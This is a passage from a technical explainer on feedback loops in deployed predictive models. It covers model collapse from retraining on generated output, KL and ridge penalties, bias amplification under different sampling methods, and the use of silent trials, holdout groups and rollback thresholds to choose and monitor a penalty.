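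Retraining on this mixture leads to the right stable point without a penalty. In the earlier notation, α = r and β = 1 − r, so the stable point αf\*/(1 − β) equals f\*. A penalty on the predictions would only move the stable point away from f\*.

The share of fresh data can decline over time and still eventually remove the whole gap, provided that the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. If the share starts at 10% and halves every round, the shares add up to only 20%, and about 81% of the initial gap remains permanently.

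Convergence is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data, because the first model's errors stay in the pool and each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last. If 10% of every addition is real, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The table assumes that the initial pool is as large as one round's additions.

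| Retraining rounds | Gap left, old data discarded | Gap left, old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 44 | 1% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 52% |

This seems to contradict Dey and Donoho, who present keeping old data as the remedy. Hardt's results assume that every model has enough data to match its training distribution exactly, so they ignore sampling error. Keeping old data slows the correction of an initial error but protects against new random errors. A developer therefore has more reason to discard old output the worse the initial model and the larger the samples. A developer who can tell real text from generated text could keep all the real text and only the newest generated text.

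Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are more pessimistic about mixtures. In their regression model, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model, and giving the synthetic data less weight does not help unless that weight shrinks towards zero. Their result differs from Hardt's because their synthetic data come from a fixed, inaccurate source, whereas the source in Hardt's loop improves with each model. The error they describe can also be small. With plenty of data and a synthetic share p, it cannot fall below about p² times the squared mismatch between the real and synthetic sources. At a share of 1%, that is 0.01% of the squared mismatch.

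### Penalties that pull towards a reference model

A penalty need not pull towards zero. If the developer penalises the squared distance from a reference model f₀, the update with β = 1 and no real data becomes

f(t+1) = (f(t) + δf₀) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 0.1, 39% of the initial gap still remains after ten rounds, but this is now the gap to f₀. The reference f₀ replaces a stable signal, so the result is as good or bad as f₀.

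For language models, the usual version is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model's probabilities p from a reference model's probabilities q is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two agree, and large when the model gives high probability to outputs that are very unlikely under the reference. Developers often use the penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. They train the model to maximise the average reward minus a coefficient c times the divergence. The reference is typically the model as it was before this training.

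Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's own probability of giving it, so that training rewards confidence. There are two possible answers, and the reference model gives the first one 60% of the time. If each round finds the best model for the current rewards, then

new log-odds = reference log-odds + (1/c) × current log-odds

The feedback strength is therefore 1/c. With c = 2, the probability of the first answer settles at 69%. With c = 0.5, the probability rises from 60% to 77%, 94% and 99.8% in three rounds, and the model soon gives only that answer, even if it is wrong. A KL penalty that is too weak delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

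In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of a model's confidence as rewards. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 6,753 programming problems. Without a KL penalty, all four rewards raised accuracy at first and then led to collapse. Within 100 steps, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and the model became almost equally confident in its right and wrong answers. In longer runs, three of the rewards instead ended with answers close to the limit of 8,192 tokens. The table compares these runs with ones that used a KL coefficient of 0.005.

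| Reward | Final accuracy, no penalty | Final accuracy, KL penalty | Final length, no penalty | Final length, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% | 8,180 | 1,170 |

For self-certainty, which rewards probabilities far from uniform, the penalty slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. By the end of the penalised run, answers were already four fifths shorter. The comparison also overstates the gain in accuracy, because the penalised run stopped at step 80 and the unpenalised one at step 200. With the other rewards, the penalty mainly changed overlong answers into very short ones, and accuracy rose slightly in two cases and fell in one. These runs used only one small coefficient, so a stronger penalty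 might do better, though it would also limit how much the model could improve.

Feedback from test cases made more difference than the KL penalty. When Jin and colleagues rewarded the same model for passing test cases, without the penalty, its accuracy was 15.4% at step 100 and its answers stayed at around 5,300 tokens. Test results depend on whether the code works, not on the model's confidence, so they provide the stable signal that the other rewards lack.

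Developers can also bring in outside information by filtering the output before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier, such as a person or a stronger model, that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. An image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits produced clearer digits after 40 rounds of retraining on filtered output, but degraded badly without the filter. For regression, Yi and colleagues prove that the model eventually converges to the verifier's beliefs, so a biased verifier can improve the model at first and later make it worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to.

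### Why outputs that behave like samples amplify bias less

How a model turns probabilities into outputs also affects how strong the loop is. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. In the training data, 67% are labelled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse", and if it labels as many photographs as are already in the data set, the share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual photographs but keeps the share at 67%. Randomness limits the loop here for much the same reason that exploration does in recommenders.

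Language models often fall between these two extremes. A setting called temperature controls how random their output is, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of one word over another. If a model favours "nurse" by two to one, retraining it on its own output raises the odds to four to one in the first round, sixteen to one in the second and 256 to one in the third. Sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves the odds on average, though they still drift through sampling error.

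Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if its models' outputs have nearly the same bias as their training data. They prove that if people add m examples per round and the model adds k, the total bias amplification is at most (m + k)/m times the initial difference in bias between outputs and data. This multiplier is the inflation factor 1/(1 − β), where β is the model's share of the new data. It is 2 when the model supplies half of the new data and 5 when it supplies 80%. The proof assumes that the difference does not grow as the data set gets larger.

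They tested this in three settings, retraining after every batch of new data:

- **Image classification.** Half of the images showed dogs. Over about 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points, because the data set kept growing.
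- **Describing who does what in a photograph.** For activities that the data associated with women, 70% of the people had the label "female", but the first model already predicted it 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this share reached 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with half. For activities associated with men, the bias grew in the other direction.
- **Completing sentences.** A small language model, GPT-2, supplied 80% of the new text. With nucleus sampling, which draws from the likeliest words that together have a 90% probability, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest whole continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The human text averaged 0.1.

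Amplification can make outputs less toxic. The human sentences were toxic 23% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the first model's outputs. Nucleus sampling kept the rate at 14.5%, while beam search lowered it to 11.5%, further from the human rate.

The image classifier also picks the most likely label, yet it stayed close to its data. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to overfitting. If a third of similar photographs in the training data are labelled "doctor", a network that has memorised those labels tends to give about a third of similar new photographs that label too. They used this idea to stabilise beam search by training GPT-2 for five times as many steps in each round, and the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. This approach encourages memorisation, which ordinary regularisation discourages. The drawbacks were that the coherence score fell from 0.35 to 0.26 and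 the share of memorised output rose from 11% to 25%. Nucleus sampling was slightly more stable without overfitting, so a developer who can choose how the model generates text has little reason to prefer the overfitted version.

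## Testing a chosen penalty before and after deployment

Teams usually choose a penalty by cross-validation. They split their records into, say, five parts, fit the model to four of them with each candidate penalty and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used for testing, then keep the penalty with the lowest average error. This helps them avoid fitting noise, which differs from one part to the next, but not the effects of feedback, because the same deployed model influenced all five parts.

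Suppose the video platform with β = 1.5 has already found the accurate penalty, δ = 1.5. It deploys a prediction of one minute, and visitors watch for 2.5 minutes. With plenty of data, the average is 2.5 minutes in every part of the log. A candidate penalty δ leads to a prediction of 2.5/(1 + δ), so its excess error, meaning the squared error beyond unavoidable noise, is

[2.5 − 2.5/(1 + δ)]²

This is 2.25 with the current penalty and zero with no penalty. If the platform relies on the test and drops the penalty, its next three predictions are 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125 minutes. Cross-validation would select a zero penalty at any feedback strength, because it only measures how well a model fits the log. Cyffers and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, an unpenalised model at its stable point has no excess error on the data it caused.

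With scarce data, cross-validation chooses a positive penalty, but mainly because the penalty suppresses noise. In the earlier high-noise example, feedback raised the best penalty on influenced data but lowered it on uninfluenced data. In the low-noise example, the formulas give nearly equal best penalties for the two kinds of data, 0.067 and 0.063. A cross-validated penalty can therefore be about right by luck, but cross-validation alone cannot show when it is.

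### Choosing the penalty on uninfluenced data

The platform can avoid this problem by ordering the videos without the model for a small random group of visitors, so that its predictions don't affect what they watch. These visitors watch the example video for one minute on average, and the platform picks the penalty that brings the model's prediction closest to that.

A single test of this kind can still give the wrong penalty. Suppose β = 0.5 and the platform has never used a penalty, so its prediction has settled at two minutes. The main log shows two minutes and the withheld group shows one. The penalty that turns two into one is δ = 1, twice the accurate value, and if the platform kept it, predictions would eventually settle at 0.67 minutes. In general, the penalty that looks best in a given round is

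β × (deployed prediction) / (uninfluenced average)

This equals β only if the deployed prediction is already accurate, so the platform should repeat the test after the next retraining. By then the deployed prediction is one minute, the main log shows 1.5 minutes, and the best penalty is 0.5.

A platform could also train directly on its withheld group and skip the penalty, but training a full model takes more records than estimating the penalty, which is a single number. If watch times have a standard deviation of five minutes, the average of 10,000 withheld views is typically off by 0.05 minutes. At β = 1.5, that error puts the chosen penalty between about 1.38 and 1.63, provided that feedback is similar across videos.

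Uninfluenced data can mislead too. A model may fail on records from before the launch because the world has changed since then. Those records may also measure the wrong thing, as when drivers need to know the actual delay. Cyffers and colleagues warn that testing on the original data can mean ignoring how society has changed. With influenced data, they worry that developers may steer people towards less varied behaviour, which is easier to predict.

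### What a test on influenced data rewards

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such steering affects forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster in the study knows how people respond and looks for the performative optimum, the forecast with the lowest error on the data it produces.

One of their examples is a drug that works better when patients expect it to. Let q be the cure rate without any forecast, f the announced rate and p the actual rate, all measured as distances from one half. For positive feedback,

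p = βf + (1 − β)q

An honest forecast of q comes true, and plain retraining leaves it unchanged. The average squared error of a forecast is

(f − p)² + (¼ − p²)

The first term measures the gap between the forecast and the actual rate, and the second measures how unpredictable individual patients are. As with the biased coin, an exaggerated forecast can lower the total by pushing the actual rate away from one half. The best forecast is (1 − β)q/(1 − 2β). If that value is out of range, or if β is at least one half, the best forecast is complete certainty.

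For a drug that would cure 60% of patients, plain retraining forecasts 60% and has an error of 0.240. The optimum looks like this:

| Feedback strength β | Forecast with the lowest error | Actual cure rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

More patients recover, but Tsoy and colleagues point out that the exaggeration makes it harder to find out which drug works best. The same formulas can also give a forecast that is too low. If the drug would cure 40% of patients, the best forecast at β = 0.5 is that it cures nobody, and the actual rate falls to 20%. The error is again 0.200, so the score is equally good whether the forecast helps patients or harms them.

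A penalty on the forecast's distance from one half would produce these forecasts only if δ = −β. So a team that tuned its penalty for the lowest error on data its own forecasts had influenced would reward extreme predictions, although the honest forecast in this example needs no penalty.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the response in advance. In one simulation, a learning algorithm started without the feedback strength (0.15) or the uninfluenced rate (70%). It soon converged to the theoretical optimum, a forecast of about 74% for an event that then happened 71% of the time.

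When feedback is self-defeating, however, the optimum shifts outcomes less than plain retraining does, though its forecasts stay biased in the long run while those of plain retraining become correct. If a team scores each forecast before people have reacted to it, an undistorted forecast gives the lowest error in any single round, and distorting forecasts helps only if the team is minimising its error over several rounds. With strong negative feedback and rapid updates, the best long-run strategy can be to alternate between extremes, such as sending drivers first to one road and then to the other.

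These results come from a model with yes-or-no outcomes and a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues expect them to carry over, at least qualitatively, to other cases where the response is weak. A team testing a penalty should check how the outcomes have changed as well as how well the model predicts them.

### Simulating feedback on real data

Before launch there is no feedback to measure, so researchers add an artificial version to a real data set. The usual procedure has five steps:

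1. Split the records at random into one batch for each retraining round, plus a test batch.
2. Fit a model to the first batch with a chosen penalty.
3. Alter the next batch according to an assumed rule for how people would respond to that model.
4. Fit a new model to the altered batch, and continue until the predictions settle.
5. Test the last model on the untouched test batch.

The team repeats the whole procedure for every combination of penalty and feedback strength. It should use the same random split each time, so that differences between splits don't affect which penalty looks best.

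The simulation isn't necessary for the one-minute video, because the formula for the stable point gives the answers. The table shows the squared error against the uninfluenced watch time.

| Feedback strength β | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1.5 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | Never settles | Never settles | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
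| 2 | Never settles | Never settles | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

A table like this is most useful when the team is unsure of β. If β could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the penalty with the smallest worst-case error is about 1.65, which keeps the error below 0.29 across the whole range. A penalty of 1.25, the middle of the range, leaves an error of 9 when β is 2.

### The credit-scoring simulation of 2020

Perdomo and colleagues used this approach in their original paper on performative prediction. They took a public data set of loan applicants and simulated a lender that predicts default with logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants could change some features, such as their number of credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Changing these features did not affect whether they would default.

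Each simulated applicant weighed the benefit of a lower risk score against the effort of changing. If the model gives a feature the weight θ, lowering that feature by c reduces the score by θc. The effort was modelled as c²/(2ε), where a larger ε makes changing easier. The benefit minus the effort is greatest at c = εθ, so applicants changed a feature more when the model gave it a larger weight. With ε = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, they would lower the feature by 0.05.

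The researchers repeated the simulation for different values of ε and tracked the distance between successive models, noting when it became numerically zero. This tests whether retraining settles, but not whether a particular penalty leads to accurate predictions, which Cyffers and colleagues tested in more recent experiments.

### House prices and law-school grades

Cyffers and colleagues predicted house prices from the Housing data set, which has 20,640 records with eight features, and students' grades from a law-school data set, which has 20,427 records with 22 features. They split each data set into five parts, using four for successive training rounds and one for testing on uninfluenced data.

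After each round, the researchers increased the effect of certain features on the outcome in proportion to the weights the last model gave them. With a feedback strength of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 on income would add 0.1 to the real effect of income on house prices. The affected features were income, average number of bedrooms and average occupancy in the housing data, and about half of the features, chosen at random, in the law-school data. The average feedback strength ranged from 0 to 0.2, and they tried 100 ridge penalties at each strength.

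With 4,000 records per round, the results on both data sets matched the theory for ample data. The best penalty rose in proportion to the feedback strength. The case for using a penalty also grew stronger, since stronger feedback made even the best-penalised model less accurate. This agreement with the theory was not guaranteed, because real features are correlated and probably don't affect outcomes perfectly linearly.

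The researchers then cut the law-school data to 100 records per round, and stronger feedback made the best model more accurate. The theory predicts this for models with more features than samples, but here there were still over four times as many samples as features. It is less clear how the best penalty changed, because the main text describes it as falling when feedback grew, in line with the theory for noisy data, while an appendix caption describes the best dropout rate as rising "as it was the case for ridge regularization". The experiment is therefore not a reliable guide for a team with little data deciding whether to raise or lower its penalty.

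Feedback on spurious features made no visible difference in either data set, which fits the small effect that the theory gives it.

### Other kinds of regularisation

The researchers repeated the experiments with three alternatives to ridge regression. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets some of them to exactly zero. Elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, here in equal parts. Dropout randomly ignores some of the model's inputs or internal units during training, so the model can't depend too much on any one of them.

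With 4,000 records, stronger feedback generally required more regularisation, whichever kind was used. Dropout helped on the housing data only when feedback was strong, perhaps because dropping even one of eight features loses a lot of information. With 100 law-school records, the best lasso penalty hardly changed as feedback grew stronger. Cyffers and colleagues suggest that 22 features may be too few for the lasso to adjust smoothly, since it adds or removes whole features. The elastic net results fell between those of lasso and ridge.

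They also trained a neural network on the credit data, using the simulation by Mofakhami and colleagues, in which rejected applicants replace some of their details with those of another person chosen at random. These replacements made the network less accurate. A penalty on the weights reduced this loss of accuracy, and the best penalty was larger when the feedback, as the researchers define it, was stronger.

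The neural-network result is harder to interpret than the others. Its measure of feedback strength is the parameter that sets the minimum chance of rejection in the original simulation. When this minimum is 90%, nearly everyone's details change, but the model's prediction can move an applicant's chance of rejection by only ten percentage points. Fewer people may change their details when the minimum is 10%, but the prediction then has a much larger effect on the chance of rejection, so Mofakhami and colleagues treat a low minimum as strong feedback. A larger penalty may therefore have helped partly because the details had become noisier, which is the usual reason to regularise.

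None of these experiments used real feedback. Cyffers and colleagues say that no available data set contains it, so they simulated the shifts, and for the two regression data sets they used the same linear rule as in their theory. The agreement shows that the theory still holds with realistic features, but it isn't evidence that home buyers or students respond linearly. The feedback in those regressions was also far too weak to make predictions diverge, so the experiments don't test whether a penalty can control a loop with β above one.

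### A silent trial before launch

Next, a team can run the model on live cases while hiding its predictions from everyone who might act on them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them.

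Silent trials often give worse results than tests on old records. *DEPLOYR* reports that twelve models for predicting laboratory results generally had an AUC several percentage points lower in silent use. Possible reasons include data that turned out to be unavailable at the moment of prediction and changes in the patients. A hospital that skipped the silent trial might later blame feedback for a drop in performance that had other causes.

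A silent model doesn't influence the data, so the trial can't show whether the penalty is large enough. It does provide recent data, unaffected by the model, to compare with the first live rounds.

### Keeping a comparison group after launch

Once the model is live, the team needs a randomly chosen group that the model doesn't influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a hospital has to create this group deliberately. It can't use patients who received a risk score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them, possibly including the score.

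The group can also become contaminated if doctors who see many scores learn which patients the model rates as high-risk and then treat similar patients without scores differently. The researchers suggest assigning each doctor to only one group, if that is ethically acceptable. On the video platform, withholding predictions for every video a visitor sees is better than withholding them for single videos, because videos compete for attention.

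The team then sets its penalty, δ, a little above the measured feedback strength, β. For β = 1.5, a margin of 0.4 gives δ = 1.9. The margin protects against a true β higher than the estimate, but if the estimate is right, predictions settle 29% too low.

If a team tests two penalties side by side, each version needs its own visitors and must train only on their data. Otherwise, each model learns from behaviour the other has influenced. The test has to run until both versions have nearly settled, which takes about seven rounds at δ = 1.9. Total watch time is a poor way to choose between them because a smaller penalty leads to higher predictions and more promotion, so visitors watch the promoted videos for longer even if the predictions are worse.

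### When to roll back

The size of successive model changes gives the earliest warning. After each retraining, the team calculates how far the predictions have moved on a fixed set of items, and divides this by the previous round's movement. For positive feedback, this ratio r should be about β/(1 + δ), or 0.52 in the example. Since β = r(1 + δ), the predictions are on course to settle at

1 / [(1 + δ)(1 − r)]

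times their accurate value. With δ = 1.9, this gives:

| Ratio of successive changes | Implied β | Settled prediction, as a multiple of the accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.77 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 or more | 2.9 or more | Never settles |

The team should roll back before the ratio reaches one. To set the threshold, it should first decide how much inflation it can tolerate and then work out the matching ratio. A platform that can accept predictions up to 50% too high would roll back at 0.77.

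Suppose β rises from 1.5 to 2.3 because visitors have come to trust the recommendations. Over the next two retrainings, the prediction for the one-minute video rises from 0.71 to 0.91 and then to 1.07 minutes. The ratio is already 0.79 by then, but the prediction doesn't pass 1.5 minutes until the eighth retraining.

The ratio is meaningless once the model has settled, because the remaining changes are mostly due to chance and tend to be about as large in one round as in the next. To measure how much chance alone can move the predictions, the team can fit two models to random halves of the same round's data. It should ignore the ratio when the changes are no larger than the difference between these two models. Drift in the outside world can also distort the ratio, as it distorts any estimate of β from successive models.

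The comparison group provides a slower but more reliable check. If the average deployed prediction exceeds the average outcome in this group by more than the tolerance, and by more than chance can explain, the team should roll back, whatever the ratio is. Growing popularity alone doesn't trigger a rollback, because it also raises watch times in the comparison group.

Mofakhami and colleagues plot a third useful quantity in their simulations, the gap between each model's error on the data they fitted it to and its error on the data that follow its deployment. This gap shows how much the latest deployment shifted the data. It should shrink as retraining settles, even under a penalty that keeps both errors high.

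Rolling back means restoring the last model that passed these checks. If the platform restores the prediction of 0.71 minutes but retrains with the same penalty, the prediction will climb again. Before retraining, the platform has to raise the penalty, here to about 2.7, and leave the rejected model's records out of the training set. Where a model has changed people's habits, even new records may reflect its influence for some time.

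### What the comparison group costs patients

The comparison group on a video platform sees a slightly worse page, but in medicine its members may miss a treatment they need. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate this harm for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin can lower the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors want to give it only to the women most likely to benefit.

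Their example is a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, after which the hospital system updates the score. They find the fewest total cases when about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, go without a score. A second method gives about 13,300 women but almost the same number of cases, so the exact size of this group matters little. Making the group somewhat too large is safer than making it too small, because a score trained on too few women can predict poorly for everyone else.

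By the paper's figures, the women without a score would have roughly 17 to 32 additional cases in total, while the score would prevent around 600 to 1,200 cases among the other women. The ranges are wide because the paper gives two estimates of the risk without a score.

The ethical argument for a comparison group is that the alternatives harm more people. If the hospital never updates the score, the score gradually becomes outdated, and if it retrains on treated patients, the model learns to rate high-risk women as low-risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the avoidable harm from either policy grows at least in proportion to the population. With a comparison group and suitably frequent updates, avoidable harm grows only in proportion to the population to the power of two thirds, so eight times as many patients means four times as much harm.

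This argument is based on total harm, but the people who bear the burden are not the ones who benefit. A woman in the comparison group goes without a score so that later patients can have a better one. The researchers accept that in some settings no one should be denied a score, and that a hospital must then use a less accurate model. They consider comparison groups easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care usually works and a missed case is rarely serious.

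Hospitals that can't withhold a score have a few other options, but none is a full substitute. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use the model, but warns that these are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. It also discusses models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models can avoid the feedback problem without a comparison group, but if they are trained on ordinary records, the hospital has to assume it knows all the important reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

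*Prediction without intervention*, a paper on missed medical appointments, favours micro-randomised trials for systems that keep changing how they act on their predictions. Such a trial randomises each decision instead of each patient, so the same person might receive a reminder call before one appointment and not before the next. Nobody goes without the model's help permanently. But an earlier call may still affect whether the patient turns up later, so attendance at appointments without a call is not entirely free of the model's influence.
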